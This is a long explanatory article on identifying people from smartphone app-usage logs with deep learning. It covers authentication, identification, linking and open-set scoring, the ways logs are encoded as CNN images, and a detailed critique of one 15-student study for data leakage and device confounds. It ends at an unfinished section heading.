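# Identifying People from Smartphone App-Usage Logs with Deep Learning: Methods, Evidence and Privacy Risks

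## What an app-usage log contains and what it means to identify someone from it

An app-usage log records which apps were active on a smartphone and when, but not what the owner read or wrote in them. Most people use their phones in fairly regular ways, and these patterns differ enough between people that software can often use them to recognise an individual, link two separate records of the same person, or estimate traits such as mental health. Researchers therefore treat app use as a behavioural biometric, meaning a habit that, like typing rhythm or gait, helps to tell one person from another.

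The idea of identifying people by their app use grew out of phone security. A password or fingerprint check verifies the user only at the moment of unlocking. *Sensor-based Continuous Authentication of Smartphones' Users Using Behavioral Biometrics* (Abuhamad, 2020) surveys an alternative, continuous authentication, in which the phone monitors behaviour in the background and asks for a fresh login when something looks wrong. *Continuous Authentication of Smartphones Based on Application Usage* (Mahbub, Komulainen and colleagues, 2018) models which apps each owner used at which part of the day, on weekdays and at weekends, and describes the result as a model of the user's "pattern of life".

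Research on daily routines gave reasons to expect patterns in app use. *Strategies and limitations in app usage and human mobility* describes regular daily rhythms in phone use and a small set of apps to which people keep returning. Psychologists drew on personality theory. *Behavioral consistency in the digital age* repeats a 1994 study of whether people respond consistently to recurring situations, treating each app as a situation. In *A Closer Look at Mobile App Usage as a Persistent Biometric*, written in 2019, Noor, Kaptan and colleagues (2021) drew each day of app use as an image and trained a neural network to recognise the owner.

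### The log and what it leaves out

Here is an invented log of one morning.

| Time | App | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 06:42:10 | Clock | opened |
| 06:42:31 | Clock | closed |
| 06:43:05 | WhatsApp | opened |
| 06:47:52 | WhatsApp | closed |
| 08:11:20 | Bus timetable | opened |
| 08:11:58 | Bus timetable | closed |

An entry in an Android phone's app-usage log contains little detail. Google's documentation for programmers, Android Developers' *Event*, lists an app's package name, a time in milliseconds and a code for the type of event, such as 1 when a screen of the app moves to the foreground and 2 when it moves to the background.

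The log shows that WhatsApp was on screen for 4 minutes and 47 seconds, but not whether the owner wrote to a sister, read a group chat or put the phone down on the table. Schmitt, Gieseler and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Screen Time* that posting, messaging, scrolling, checking a notification and opening an app by mistake all produce identical entries in their data. They add that ethics reviewers frequently rate such data as low-risk because it has no content. Yet even these six lines suggest an alarm at about 6:40 and a bus journey after 8:00.

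### Kinds of record

Studies in this field use quite different records under similar names, and a result from one kind does not carry over automatically to another.

The simplest kind of app-usage data is a list of installed apps. *On the Unicity of Smartphone Applications* (Achara, Acs and Castelluccia, 2015) used such lists from 54,893 Android users. These lists have no timestamps and include apps that the owner installed and forgot.

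A list of the apps someone used in a month comes closer to behaviour. In *Temporal and cultural limits of privacy in smartphone app usage*, Sekara, Alessandretti and colleagues (2021) recorded whether each of 3.5 million people had used each app in a given month. They left out apps that people had installed but never used. Each person's set of yes-or-no entries is an app fingerprint. The average person had used 23 apps in a month. The invented morning above would add three yeses to the fingerprint, but the fingerprint would not include the early alarm.

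Logs of foreground app openings preserve their timing. Schmitt and colleagues had 4.57 million events from 1,972 people who used *one sec*, an app that interrupts the opening of distracting apps. However, *one sec* logs only the apps each user has set it to monitor, on average fewer than four per person. Two of the three groups also lacked the data needed to calculate session length.

Calculating how long an app was used requires both an opening and a closing time. *Open-source smartphone app and tools for measuring, quantifying, and visualizing technology use* (Geyer, Ellis and colleagues, 2021) subtracts one timestamp from the next and adds up the differences for each app. Many studies then keep only the daily totals. *Behavioral consistency in the digital age*, for example, used the number of openings and the seconds of use per day for 21 common apps. Such totals omit the time of day,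 so five minutes of WhatsApp at dawn counts the same as five minutes at midnight.

Background network events differ from the other kinds of record. In the data of Noor and colleagues, an entry marks a moment when an app was sending or receiving data, which can happen whether or not anyone is using the phone. The 15 students in that study produced an average of 666,771 entries each over an average of 297 days, or roughly 2,200 a day. The most frequent item was a Google system process that users don't open themselves. The Danish teenagers in the study by Schmitt and colleagues opened their monitored social media apps about 44 times a day before any intervention. The two figures cover different apps, but the gap is large enough to show that a network log partly records the phone's own activity.

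### Four tasks that people often confuse

"Recognising someone" can refer to any of four tasks.

*Authentication* means confirming that the person using the phone is its owner. The software compares recent behaviour with a stored model of one person and accepts or rejects the match. The method of Mahbub and colleagues could detect an intruder after about two and a half minutes of app use, drawing on 30 minutes of past use.

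*Identification* means picking the person who produced a record from a list of known people. It is much harder than authentication because the software has to compare the record with everyone on the list. A method that wrongly accepts one stranger in a hundred may be tolerable in a phone lock, since few thieves would get past it. If the same method were run against a list of a million people, it would return about 10,000 wrong matches.

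*Linking* connects two unnamed records of the same person. Schmitt and colleagues split each participant's log into an earlier and a later half and measured how often software correctly paired the halves. Linking is a form of re-identification, a term that also covers the further step of connecting a record to a named person.

*Attribute inference* is guessing a trait from other data, and it doesn't require knowing who the person is. *Using Smartphone-Tracked Behavioral Markers to Recognize Depression and Anxiety Symptoms* combined the times at which people opened and closed apps with their location, without storing the content of messages, calls or searches. A company could use such a guess to choose an advertisement, for instance, without learning whose phone it was.

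Identification can be closed-set or open-set, and the difference matters for nearly every score in this field. Phillips, Grother and Micheals (2011), in *Evaluation Methods in Face Recognition*, call the stored records of known people the gallery and the new record the probe. In closed-set identification, the probe always comes from someone in the gallery, and the software only has to determine which person. In open-set identification, the probe may come from a stranger, so the software must first determine whether the person is in the gallery. If the best match scores below a set threshold, it returns no name. A higher threshold produces fewer false alarms but misses more of the people who are in the gallery.

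*Are you In or Out (of gallery)?* (2025) observes that most academic tests of face recognition use closed sets, in which the person sought is always in the gallery, while real searches are open, so the person may be missing. Police have arrested innocent people because the software's top match was wrong and the person they wanted was not in the gallery. Searches by app use would face the same problem. *Behavioral consistency in the digital age* suggests that investigators who know a suspect's past phone use could look for the suspect's new phone by narrowing about 1,000 phones down to 10, with a 25% risk of missing it. That figure assumes the new phone is among the 1,000. If it is not, the software still selects ten phones that all belong to innocent people.

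Linking records to the same person does not by itself reveal that person's name. Companies and researchers often hold pseudonymised data, in which a code replaces each name while the person's records stay together. If software establishes that code 4471 in one dataset and code 902 in another belong to the same person, that person is still unnamed. Sekara and colleagues acknowledge that singling out one fingerprint in their own work does not directly yield a name or address, but combining the data with other sources makes this possible. If the second dataset holds an email address beside code 902, the link connects that address to everything recorded under code 4471. How much harm a link does therefore depends on what other data its holder has, which depends partly on who collects the logs.

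### How software learns to recognise a person

A neural network is a series of simple calculations that use adjustable numbers called weights. The input is a list of numbers, such as the pixel values of an image. Each unit in the network multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function to the next layer. The last layer gives a score for each possible answer, which here means each candidate person. During training, a program feeds in examples with known answers, measures how far the scores are from those answers, and changes each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats these steps many thousands of times.

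A convolutional neural network (CNN) is a neural network for images. It slides a small grid of weights, typically three pixels by three, across the image and calculates how strongly each patch matches the pattern in the grid. In a day image, where apps run along one side and time of day along the other, one grid might detect a short streak along the time axis, which shows that one app was in use for several minutes. The network then keeps only the strongest response in each small block, which shrinks the image, and later layers combine these responses into larger patterns. The network learns the patterns during training.

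The CNN of Noor and colleagues had 15 outputs, one per student, which always added up to 1. Given a day's log from a sixteenth student, it would still rank one of the 15 highest. Without an added threshold, a network of this design can only do closed-set identification.

The network also had about 1.2 million weights, and a network of that size can come close to memorising its examples. Researchers therefore use training data to set the weights and separate test data to check whether the network recognises new examples. In many studies, they also hold back validation data for choosing settings during development. In five-fold cross-validation, they split the data into five parts and test on each part in turn after training on the other four.

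How researchers divide records into training and test sets affects what a score shows. *Behavioral consistency in the digital age* trained its software on six days of each person's use and tested it on the seventh, so the test day always came later. Noor and colleagues shuffled their images before dividing them, so a test day could fall between two training days. A good score on shuffled days shows that software can identify people within the period it was trained on, which is weaker evidence that it could identify them a month later. A worse fault is data leakage, where information about the test records reaches the model during training or preparation, for instance because near-copies of the same record appear in both sets. Leakage makes the score too high, and readers can't detect it from the score alone.

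### Scores and what chance would give

A test might use ten days of logs from each of 15 people, 150 days in all. For each day, the software ranks the 15 people from most to least likely to have produced the log. If the right person comes first on 130 days, top-1 accuracy is 130 out of 150, or 87%. If the right person is among the first five on 149 days, top-5 accuracy is 99%.

The F-score takes more arithmetic. Suppose the software attributes 12 of the 150 days to one participant, Anna, and 9 of those really are hers. Precision is the share of these attributions that are right: 9/12, or 0.75. Recall is the share of Anna's ten days that the software found: 9/10, or 0.90. The F-score is their harmonic mean:

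F = 2 × (0.75 × 0.90) / (0.75 + 0.90) = 0.82

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers, so a high recall can't make up for a low precision, or the reverse. Software that attributed all 150 days to Anna would have perfect recall but an F-score of only 0.125. When software makes one attribution per record and researchers pool the counts for everyone, the F-score equals top-1 accuracy, because every wrong attribution is a false positive for one person and a false negative for another. An F-score and a top-1 accuracy are therefore roughly comparable if the tests included similar numbers of people.

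That condition is the important one. Take the same test with 1,500 people.

| | 15 people | 1,500 people |
|---|---|---|
| Top-1 accuracy by pure guessing | 6.7% | 0.067% |
| Top-5 accuracy by pure guessing | 33% | 0.33% |
| Average rank of the right person, if one stranger in 100 fits better | about 1 | about 16 |

The last row shows why scores fall as lists grow. Suppose that on any test day, one stranger in a hundred fits the record better than its owner does. Among 14 strangers, the owner comes first about 87% of the time (0.99 to the 14th power). Among 1,499 strangers, about 15 fit better, so the owner drops to around sixteenth place, even though the software and everyone's habits are the same. Real scores fall more gently because some days are so distinctive that hardly any stranger comes close. In an older test of face recognition by NIST, the US standards institute, the best program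 put the right person first about 92% of the time in a database of 1.6 million criminal records, and accuracy fell by about the same number of percentage points each time the database grew tenfold.

Many studies report how many times better than chance their software performed. This measure is useful, but it makes results from tests with many people look better. Perfect accuracy among 15 people is only 15 times chance, while a top-1 accuracy of 15% among 1,500 people is 225 times chance, even though the software is wrong on 85 days out of 100. Phillips and colleagues suggest counting how often the right person falls within a fixed percentage of the list, such as the top 10%, which removes the effect of the list's size. Anyone acting on the result still needs to know how many people that percentage contains.

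## Turning a day of app use into an image

A CNN takes a grid of numbers as input, but a log is a list of events, so researchers have to decide how to convert the log into a grid. Noor and colleagues drew one image per student per day, running from midnight to midnight. Their choices in designing these images limited what the network could learn.

### Placing events on a grid

The 15 logs contained 443 different app names, and each name has its own column in the image. Some apps have several names. Google Maps takes up at least six columns because its background services appear under separate names, and one of those names looks like a cut-off copy of another.

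Noor and colleagues used one row for every three minutes of the day, or 480 rows, because one row per minute would have made a strip 443 pixels wide and 1,440 tall. Each event appears as a dot where its app's column crosses the row for its time.

The invented morning from the previous section would put dots in three rows, if each app exchanged data while it was open. The row for 06:42 to 06:45 would have dots for Clock and WhatsApp, the next row would have one for WhatsApp, and the row for 08:09 to 08:12 would have one for the bus timetable. Most of the grid stays empty. The average student used 81 of the 443 apps, so about 360 columns are blank in all of that student's images. The columns with dots amount to an app fingerprint, even without the timing.

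### Three rules for brightness

The brightness of a dot depends on how common the app is, measured as its share of all events. Noor and colleagues tried three ways of counting that share, and made a separate set of images with each:

- **GLOBAL** counts the events of all 15 students over the whole study.
- **LOCAL** counts one student's events over that student's whole record.
- **PERDAY** counts one student's events on the day in the image.

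Suppose mail accounts for 7% of everyone's events, 20% of Anna's, and 50% of Anna's on a quiet Tuesday. A lone mail event on that Tuesday gets a brightness of 0.07 under GLOBAL, 0.20 under LOCAL and 0.50 under PERDAY.

Under GLOBAL, a given app has the same basic brightness for every student, so people differ mainly in where their dots fall. The brightest columns may not be the most personal. For example, the second most frequent name in the data is *com.netscale.phonemonitor*, which sounds like monitoring software and accounts for 8.1% of events, more than Facebook. Under LOCAL and PERDAY, the brightness also carries information about the person. But drawing a single day under LOCAL requires already knowing which other days belong to the same student.

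Several apps often share a three-minute window. For those windows, the brightness of app *i* is

brightness of *i* = (nᵢ × sᵢ) / Σⱼ (nⱼ × sⱼ)

where nᵢ is the number of events from app *i* in the window, sᵢ is its share under the chosen rule, and the sum runs over all apps in the window. Take three mail events and one maps event, with shares of 0.07 and 0.03, which are close to the real figures for Gmail and Google Maps in the data.

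| | Events × share | Brightness |
|---|---|---|
| Mail | 3 × 0.07 = 0.21 | 0.21 / 0.24 = 0.875 |
| Maps | 1 × 0.03 = 0.03 | 0.03 / 0.24 = 0.125 |

Counting events alone would have given 0.75 and 0.25, so the formula makes the more popular app even brighter. The values in a shared window always add up to 1, so the image does not show how busy the phone was. For example, thirty mail events and ten maps events would look exactly the same as three mail events and one maps event.

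The formula also makes an app's brightness jump when a second app appears in the same window. Noor and colleagues introduce it only for windows with more than one app, so an app on its own keeps its plain share. In a GLOBAL image, a lone mail event has a brightness of 0.07, but the same event beside a single maps event has one of 0.70. It is hard to see what difference in behaviour this tenfold change could represent. Applying the formula to every window would not solve the problem, because a lone app would then have a brightness of 1 under all three rules, and the rules would differ much less.

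### Blurring and shrinking

The procedure produced 4,451 images, which is few for a network with 1.2 million weights. Noor and colleagues therefore made 15 versions of each image, using Gaussian blurs of sizes 1 to 15, for a total of 66,765. A Gaussian blur turns each dot into a smudge by replacing every pixel with a weighted average of itself and its neighbours, with weights that fall off with distance along a bell curve.

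The paper does not define "size". If it is the width of the filter in pixels, size 1 changes nothing and size 15 spreads a dot over seven columns (21 minutes) on either side. If it is the standard deviation of the bell curve, size 15 spreads a dot over about 45 columns (more than two hours) on either side.

Noor and colleagues blurred the images to get more training examples and to hide exactly which apps a student used while leaving the times of activity visible. Blurring achieves the second aim. It also increases the number of images, but it adds no days of data, since all 15 versions show the same student on the same date. These near-copies also create a risk of data leakage.

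*TabSOM* (Chushig-Muzo, Rodríguez de Cara and colleagues, 2026) uses blurring without increasing the number of examples. It turns medical and chemical tables into images, stacking a sharp and a smoother version as layers of one image, much as a photograph has red, green and blue layers. The sharp layer gives the network precise positions, and the smooth one fills in the area around them, which suits filters that look for local patterns. However, when the paper tested an older conversion method on four datasets, adding blur raised the score on two and lowered it on the other two, and the scores varied widely between runs.

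After blurring, Noor and colleagues shrank each image from 443 by 480 pixels to 50 by 50. Each new pixel covers about nine apps and 29 minutes, or about 85 of the original cells. Alarms at 06:20 and 06:40 therefore fall in the same row, and nine different apps can produce the same dot. Noor and colleagues do not name the resizing method, which could affect which events remain visible. A method that averages all 85 cells keeps a faint trace of each event. One that samples only a few cells would miss many isolated dots in the sharper images but keep the smudges in the blurred ones.

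### Why the order of the columns matters

The columns are in alphabetical order because Noor and colleagues numbered the apps with *LabelEncoder*, a tool from the Python library scikit-learn that sorts names and counts up from zero. In the documentation's example, Amsterdam becomes 0, Paris 1 and Tokyo 2. The documentation recommends the tool for numbering the answers a model should predict, which here would be the students, and not for numbering the model's inputs.

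Android package names usually begin with the developer's web address in reverse, so the order partly groups apps by developer. Facebook's main app is close to Messenger, and Google's apps form a long block. But among the 50 most frequent names, WhatsApp falls between a weather app and a word game, and Gmail is far from Android's own email app.

The order of the apps matters for a CNN, although most methods for tables ignore the order of the columns. At 50 by 50 pixels, the CNN's three-by-three grid covers about 27 apps and 86 minutes, and the network applies the same weights everywhere in the image. This makes sense along the time axis, because a streak means continued activity at any hour of the day. But two neighbouring dots along the app axis might mean two Google services in one part of the image and WhatsApp with a weather app in another. Later layers take account of position, so the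 network can partly compensate, but it has to learn to do so from the data.

Shrinking the image makes the problem worse because it merges columns permanently. Merging neighbours without a meaningful order is arbitrary and can destroy useful signal, according to *GOTabPFN* (2026), a method for tables with very many columns. The method therefore puts related columns side by side before merging them.

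How much the layout matters depends on the data. In *Image generator for tabular data based on non-Euclidean metrics for CNN-based classification*, Lin and Wu (2026) arranged the same simulated tables in six ways and trained the same CNN architecture on each. When the columns were correlated, accuracy ranged from about 60% to 78%, and the best layout placed correlated columns together. All six layouts scored around 50%, no better than guessing, when the columns were independent, although most of the columns in that test were pure noise.

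*Image Classifiers for Network Intrusions* (2021), which turns records of internet traffic into small images, acknowledges the same weakness and suggests shuffling the columns to see whether accuracy changes. Noor and colleagues don't report doing this, though it would be easy to do with their data. If their network did just as well with shuffled columns, the alphabetical layout would have contributed nothing.

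A better order is also possible. Zhu, Brettin and colleagues (2021), in *Converting tabular data into images for deep learning with convolutional neural networks*, rank all pairs of columns by how much their values differ, and all pairs of pixels by how far apart they are. They then measure the mismatch between the two rankings:

error = Σ |rᵢⱼ − qᵢⱼ|

Here rᵢⱼ is the rank of the difference between columns *i* and *j*, qᵢⱼ is the rank of the distance between the pixels that hold them, and the sum runs over all pairs. The program repeatedly swaps two columns when that lowers the error, and stops when further swaps make little difference. With app logs, a version of this method could place apps together if people tend to use them on the same days or at the same hours.

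### Other ways to encode a log

The simplest alternative to an image is a table of daily totals for each app, such as the one in *Behavioral consistency in the digital age*.

Schmitt and colleagues tried several encodings on the same logs. One was a weekly heatmap that divided the week into 224 bins of 45 minutes and counted the app openings in each, without recording which apps they were. The software compared heatmaps bin by bin, as lists of numbers rather than as pictures, so shuffling the bins in the same way for everyone would not have changed the results. Even without app names, comparing heatmaps matched people to their own later logs far more often than chance.

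A heatmap can also capture things other than habit. The timestamps of the worldwide users in that study were in universal time, with no record of local time. When Schmitt and colleagues sorted these users into five groups by their heatmaps, the groups differed mainly in the hours when people used their phones least, and probably reflected time zones.

Their transition table gives the share of all moves that go from each app to each other app. The invented morning contains two moves, from Clock to WhatsApp and from WhatsApp to the bus timetable, so each gets 0.5. The result would be the same if the bus timetable had followed WhatsApp after ten seconds instead of 83 minutes. The number of cells is the square of the number of apps, so a full table for Noor and colleagues' 443 apps would have 196,249 cells, nearly all of them empty.

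Another approach is to learn a vector for each app, a short list of numbers that gives its position in an abstract space. *iPhone's Digital Marketplace* (2017) learned these vectors from the order in which people made purchases inside apps, which placed apps that appeared in similar contexts close together. In *App2Vec*, Wang, Li and colleagues also took account of when and where people used each app, and they criticise earlier work for treating apps as independent items. Ordering apps by their learned vectors could be more meaningful than ordering them alphabetically, but it could also make people harder to recognise. If two messaging apps have nearly the same vector, the software may overlook that one person uses WhatsApp and another uses Signal, even though this difference could be what tells them apart.

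Researchers have also turned other phone signals into images. Benegui and Ionescu (2021), in *Convolutional Neural Networks for User Identification based on Motion Sensors*, used the phone's movement during a single tap on the screen. The accelerometer and gyroscope each measure three directions, which gives six signals of about 150 values each over 1.5 seconds. If the six signals were simply stacked as rows, a three-by-three filter could compare only signals in neighbouring rows. Benegui and Ionescu therefore repeated the rows in a sequence of 25, so that every set of three signals appears side by side somewhere and the filter can compare them. This solves the problem of arbitrary neighbours for six signals, which form only 20 sets of three, but it would not work for 443 apps, which form more than 14 million.

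| Encoding | Keeps | Loses |
|---|---|---|
| Day image, 50 by 50 | Time of day to about half an hour; rough position of the app in the alphabet | Exact app, order of events within half an hour, day of the week |
| Daily totals | Which apps, how often and for how long | Time of day, order |
| Weekly heatmap | Daily and weekly rhythm | Which apps, order, changes from week to week |
| Transition table | Order of apps | Time of day, length of pauses |
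| Learned app vectors | Which apps have similar uses | Differences between similar apps |
| Motion image | Hand movement during one tap | Which app, daily routine |

### When an image is better than a table

An image can help only if neighbouring pixels are related. Zhu and colleagues tested their optimised layout by predicting how cancer cells respond to drugs. Their images were also 50 by 50 pixels, but each pixel held one gene or one property of a drug. On the dataset with the larger gain of the two, a CNN using these images explained 85.6% of the variation in response. A neural network using the plain table explained 83.4%, and boosted decision trees, which add up many small trees that each correct the errors of the earlier ones, explained 82.5%. The improvement is modest given that the layout was designed to suit the CNN, and Zhu and colleagues expect no benefit where the columns are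 independent.

A poor conversion can make a CNN perform much worse. Chushig-Muzo and colleagues tested the same CNN with images from 13 conversion methods. On a diabetes dataset, the scores ranged from 0.52 to 0.82, where 0.5 is guessing. Drawing each value as a bar in a fixed place scored 0.81, well ahead of several methods that calculate an elaborate layout. Methods that work directly on tables remain hard to beat. *TabArena* (2025), a continuously updated comparison, found that boosted trees were still among the strongest methods, and that deep learning matched them when it had more computing time and combined several models.

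The strongest argument for turning app logs into images is that a CNN tolerates shifts in time, because it looks for the same pattern everywhere. Someone who picks up the phone at 06:40 one day and 07:05 the next has much the same habit, but a table with a column for each three-minute window puts the two events in unrelated columns. A CNN can tolerate these shifts without treating the apps as a spatial axis. It could slide its filters along time alone and handle each app as a separate input channel. The order of the apps would then be irrelevant, but each filter would need many more weights.

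The motion study gives a rough idea of how much the image itself helps. Benegui and Ionescu tested three ways of deciding whether a tap came from the phone's owner. Summary statistics such as means and correlations gave 87.9% accuracy. A recurrent network, which processes the six signals in time order without an image, gave 94.7%, and the CNN with images gave 96.7%. Unlike the summary statistics, both networks had first trained on taps from 50 other people. The image therefore accounts for at most two of the 8.8 percentage points gained over the statistics.

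Noor and colleagues made no comparable test. In a one-page conference abstract, they describe their grids as matrices "treated as images", and the only other classifier they tried, AdaBoost, was given the same pixels in a single row. A table of app totals, or of activity by hour, would have been a fairer comparison.

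## What the network learned from 15 students' phones, and whether the score stands

Noor and colleagues report an F-score of 96.8% for recognising which of 15 students produced a day image. Guessing would score about 6.7%. They conclude that some habits of phone use persist for many months, whereas earlier work assumed that behaviour drifts and recognition software needs constant updating. Their published procedure does not support that conclusion, because shuffling the days removed the gap in time between training and test data that a test of persistence needs. The procedure also probably inflated the score, because blurred copies of the same day seem to have ended up in both sets.

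### The logs, the network and the test

The logs begin between January and May 2012 and end between November 2012 and September 2013. Each covers between 168 and 414 days. Colleagues at another university supplied the logs, and Noor et al. acknowledge that they know little about how the data were collected, including the brands of phone.

The logs probably come from NetSense, a study at the University of Notre Dame. Striegel's *Curriculum Vitae* (2018) says NetSense followed nearly 200 first-year students from August 2011. It also lists a 2015 paper on app use as a biometric that he wrote with Tempestt Neal, a co-author of the CNN study. If NetSense is the source, the 15 students are a small fraction of its participants, and the CNN study does not explain how they were chosen.

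The network has three convolutional layers with 32, 32 and 64 filters. The grid shrinks after each one, from 50 by 50 to 25 by 25, then 12 by 12, then 6 by 6. A layer of 512 units then combines the results and passes them to the output layer.

| Part of the network | Weights |
|---|---|
| Three convolutional layers | 28,064 |
| Layer of 512 units | 1,180,160 |
| Output layer | 7,695 |
| Total | 1,215,919 |

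About 97% of the weights are in the layer of 512 units. This layer has separate weights for each of the 36 positions in the final grid, which are spaced about 70 app columns and nearly four hours apart. Most of the network's capacity is therefore used to learn where patterns occur in the image.

Noor and colleagues shuffled all 66,765 images and divided them into five folds of 13,353 for cross-validation. In each round, they also held back a fifth of the training images for validation, which left about 42,700 images for setting the weights. The network went through these images 20 times.

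The comparison model was AdaBoost, which combines many simple classifiers, trained with scikit-learn's default settings. Those settings use 50 decision trees, each of which tests only whether a single pixel's brightness is above a threshold. Fifty such tests are very few for telling 15 people apart, so AdaBoost was a weak competitor.

They ran four experiments on each of the three image types. One used all the images, one only the lighter blurs (sizes 1 to 7), and one only the heavier blurs (sizes 8 to 15). The last, called DROPOUT, removed 20% of the images at random to imitate periods when people were not using their phones.

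| Change | Effect on the CNN | Effect on AdaBoost |
|---|---|---|
| Heavier blur instead of lighter blur | Score rises | Score falls |
| GLOBAL images instead of LOCAL or PERDAY | Score is much lower | Score comes closest to the CNN's |
| 20% of images removed | Score falls by 3.47% on average | Score falls by 7.8% on average |

### Copies of the same day in training and test data

The paper describes blurring and then shrinking the images before shuffling and splitting them. If the program followed that order, the 15 versions of each day were scattered at random across the five folds.

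For each test image, the dataset contains 14 other versions of the same student's same day, and each has an 80% chance of landing in one of the other four folds.

| For one test image | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Expected siblings in the other four folds | 14 × 0.8 | 11.2 |
| Expected siblings left after setting aside validation images | 14 × 0.8 × 0.8 | 9.0 |
| Chance that no sibling is in the other four folds | 0.2¹⁴ | about 1 in 6 billion |
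| Chance that at least one of the two closest blur sizes is in the other four folds | 1 − 0.2² | 96% |

The last row applies to blur sizes 2 to 14, which have a neighbour on each side. A test image comes from a day absent from the training data only if all 15 versions of that day land in the same fold. The chance of this happening for even one of the 4,451 days is about 1 in 1.4 million. In practice, then, every test image came from a day that also had images in the training data, which is data leakage.

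The siblings are probably very similar. If blur size means the width of the filter, a blur of size 9 spreads a dot by four columns on each side, or about half a pixel in the final image. A program could therefore score close to 100% by finding the most similar training image and copying its label, without learning anything about the student's habits. The validation images also had siblings in the training data, so testing on them could not have revealed the problem.

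The leak could also explain much of the CNN's lead over AdaBoost, which Noor and colleagues attribute to the patterns that the CNN learned. Both methods had access to the same copies, but only the CNN, with 1.2 million weights, could memorise thousands of days. AdaBoost used only 50 questions, each about one pixel.

The network may have learned something real despite the leak. GLOBAL images had just as many near-copies as the other types, yet the CNN did much worse on them, so near-copies alone did not guarantee a high score. The program may also have kept all versions of each day in the same fold without the paper mentioning it. The paper says only that the shuffling was meant to prevent a fold from consisting entirely of consecutive days.

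A separate leak affects the LOCAL images. The brightness of an app's dot depends on the app's share of the student's whole record, including the test days. Suppose mail makes up 20% of Anna's events and 5% of Ben's. Whenever mail is the only app in a three-minute window, its dot has a brightness of 0.20 in Anna's images and 0.05 in Ben's, so the brightness can reveal whose image it is.

PERDAY images avoid this problem because their brightness depends only on the day shown. The CNN did well on them too, so this problem can't be the only reason for its high scores. GLOBAL shares also include the test days, but they are the same for every student, so they reveal very little about a student's identity.

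### Why shuffling cannot show that habits last

Noor and colleagues argue that shuffling the days strengthens their case. Many earlier systems compare new behaviour only with recent behaviour, on the assumption that habits change. Noor and colleagues instead mixed days from the whole period, never updated the network, and chose a CNN partly because it does not learn the order of the days. They reason that the network must have found something permanent, because it still recognised the students.

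A CNN can recognise someone without finding any pattern that lasts. Suppose Anna used completely different apps every month, at different hours. Even if all versions of each day stayed together, about 24 of each month's 30 days would go into training. The network could learn a separate pattern for each month and get a high score for Anna, although none of her habits lasted longer than a month.

Noor and colleagues shuffled the images because days close together tend to look alike. But shuffling puts those similar days in both the training and test folds, which makes the test easier. Even with the copies kept together, 96% of test days would have the day before or the day after in the training folds. Keeping neighbouring days in the same fold would have made the test harder.

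Research on another behavioural biometric gives a rough idea of how much this can matter. In *FETA*, Georgiev, Eberz and colleagues (2022) recorded 515 people swiping and scrolling on phones, most of them over several days, and measured the effect of common testing faults on the results. They used the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where software wrongly rejects owners as often as it wrongly accepts other people. Choosing training swipes at random, instead of using the earliest ones, changed the rate by 3.8 percentage points. In a common test setup, several such choices together changed it by 8.9 points.

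These figures don't transfer directly to app use, because a person's swipes also depend on hand size and grip, which change slowly, while someone can install or abandon an app in a day. The problem is common, though. Of the 30 touch studies that Georgiev and colleagues reviewed, 18% selected training data at random and another 30% did not clearly explain how they selected it.

The logs of Noor and colleagues also start and end at different times, which could help the network identify students. An image from the summer of 2013 can come only from a student whose log runs that late. App names and background services change with software updates, so the network might learn to estimate an image's date and rule out students whose logs don't cover it.

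### Does the network rely on when or on which?

Noor and colleagues claim that the CNN learned mainly about when students used apps, and less about which ones. Heavier blur raised the CNN's scores and lowered AdaBoost's, and they reason that a method that improves when blur hides the exact apps must rely on timing.

The leak could also explain this result. Heavily blurred versions of a day resemble one another more than lightly blurred ones do, because going from size 14 to 15 increases the blur by only 7%, while going from 1 to 2 doubles it. The heavy-blur experiment also had eight versions of each day instead of seven, so it had 14% more images. If the CNN was partly matching copies, it should have done better with heavier blur, whether or not timing mattered.

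Gaussian blur also does not separate timing from app choice, because it spreads each dot equally along both axes. Blur that makes an app hard to tell from its alphabetical neighbours also makes the time less precise. Even if a dot spreads across 45 columns on each side, its centre still shows roughly where the app falls among the 443 apps in alphabetical order, so someone who mostly uses apps near the start would still look different from someone who mostly uses apps near the end.

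Noor and colleagues also show the network's internal responses to two test images. In later layers, separate dots turn into broad patches, which the researchers interpret as times of activity. However, repeatedly combining neighbouring pixels and shrinking the grid tends to produce broad patches from any sparse image. The patches are also broad along the app axis, not only the time axis.

A simple, direct test would be to train one classifier on the row totals, which give the student's activity at each time of day regardless of app, and another on the column totals, which give the student's use of each app regardless of time. Comparing their accuracy would show which kind of information identifies people better.

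The GLOBAL results may be evidence that timing is not the main clue. Under GLOBAL, the network still sees every time at which an app was active, but brightness no longer reflects the student's own preferences. If timing were the main clue, we might expect this change to do little harm, yet the CNN's score fell sharply. Noor and colleagues suggest the score fell because many students use the same apps at similar times. If so, timing is less distinctive than their main conclusion implies.

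### The person or the phone?

Because the logs record network traffic, many entries reflect the phone's own activity. The paper's list of the 50 most frequent entries includes Google's login service, its messaging service, and several processes that determine the phone's location. Google Maps' background services account for about 6.9% of all entries, twice the share of the main Maps app. Entries with names that look like background services make up at least 38% of the total.

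Some entries reveal the type of phone or its software. The list includes the home screen and a background weather service made by the phone manufacturer HTC, and two processes from CyanogenMod, a version of Android that people could install to replace the one on their phone. One of these processes, apparently for collecting statistics, accounts for 2.9% of all entries. If only a few students had CyanogenMod, a dot in that column would rule out most of the others.

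Telling 15 people apart takes very few such clues, since four independent yes-or-no facts can separate up to 16 people if each divides the group in half. Knowing whether a phone has HTC's home screen, CyanogenMod, a particular security app and a particular news app might be almost enough. The first two describe the phone, and the other two describe a choice the owner may have made once and then forgotten. For example, USA Today's notification service appears more often in the list than the USA Today app itself.

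Georgiev and colleagues found a similar effect with touch data, where mixing phone models in one test changed the equal error rate by 3.2 to 5.8 percentage points. They point out that a thief normally uses the victim's own phone, so a realistic test should compare people on the same model. The phone affects their data through the way its sensors measure a swipe, while app logs may contain the phone's name.

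Whether it matters if the network recognises the owner or only the device depends on the purpose. Recognising the device is useless for phone security, because Anna's phone keeps the same home screen and background services when a thief uses it. A company that wants to link two records of the same phone may not care which the network has recognised, at least until the owner buys a new phone. Noor and colleagues suggest that police could use app data to help identify someone who left a phone at a crime scene. The network would then have to recognise the person, especially if the earlier records came from a different phone.

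Some students also had busier phones than others. The largest log has nearly six times as many entries as the smallest, although part of this difference arises because the logs cover different lengths of time. Members of the same research group had recognised this problem a few months earlier. *Authenticating Phone Users Using a Gait-Based Histogram Approach on Mobile App Sessions* (Neal, Noor and colleagues, 2019) divided 181 people by low, medium and high activity, because telling very active users from inactive ones would be trivial. The study of 15 students did not control for activity.

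### The inactivity test removed almost no days

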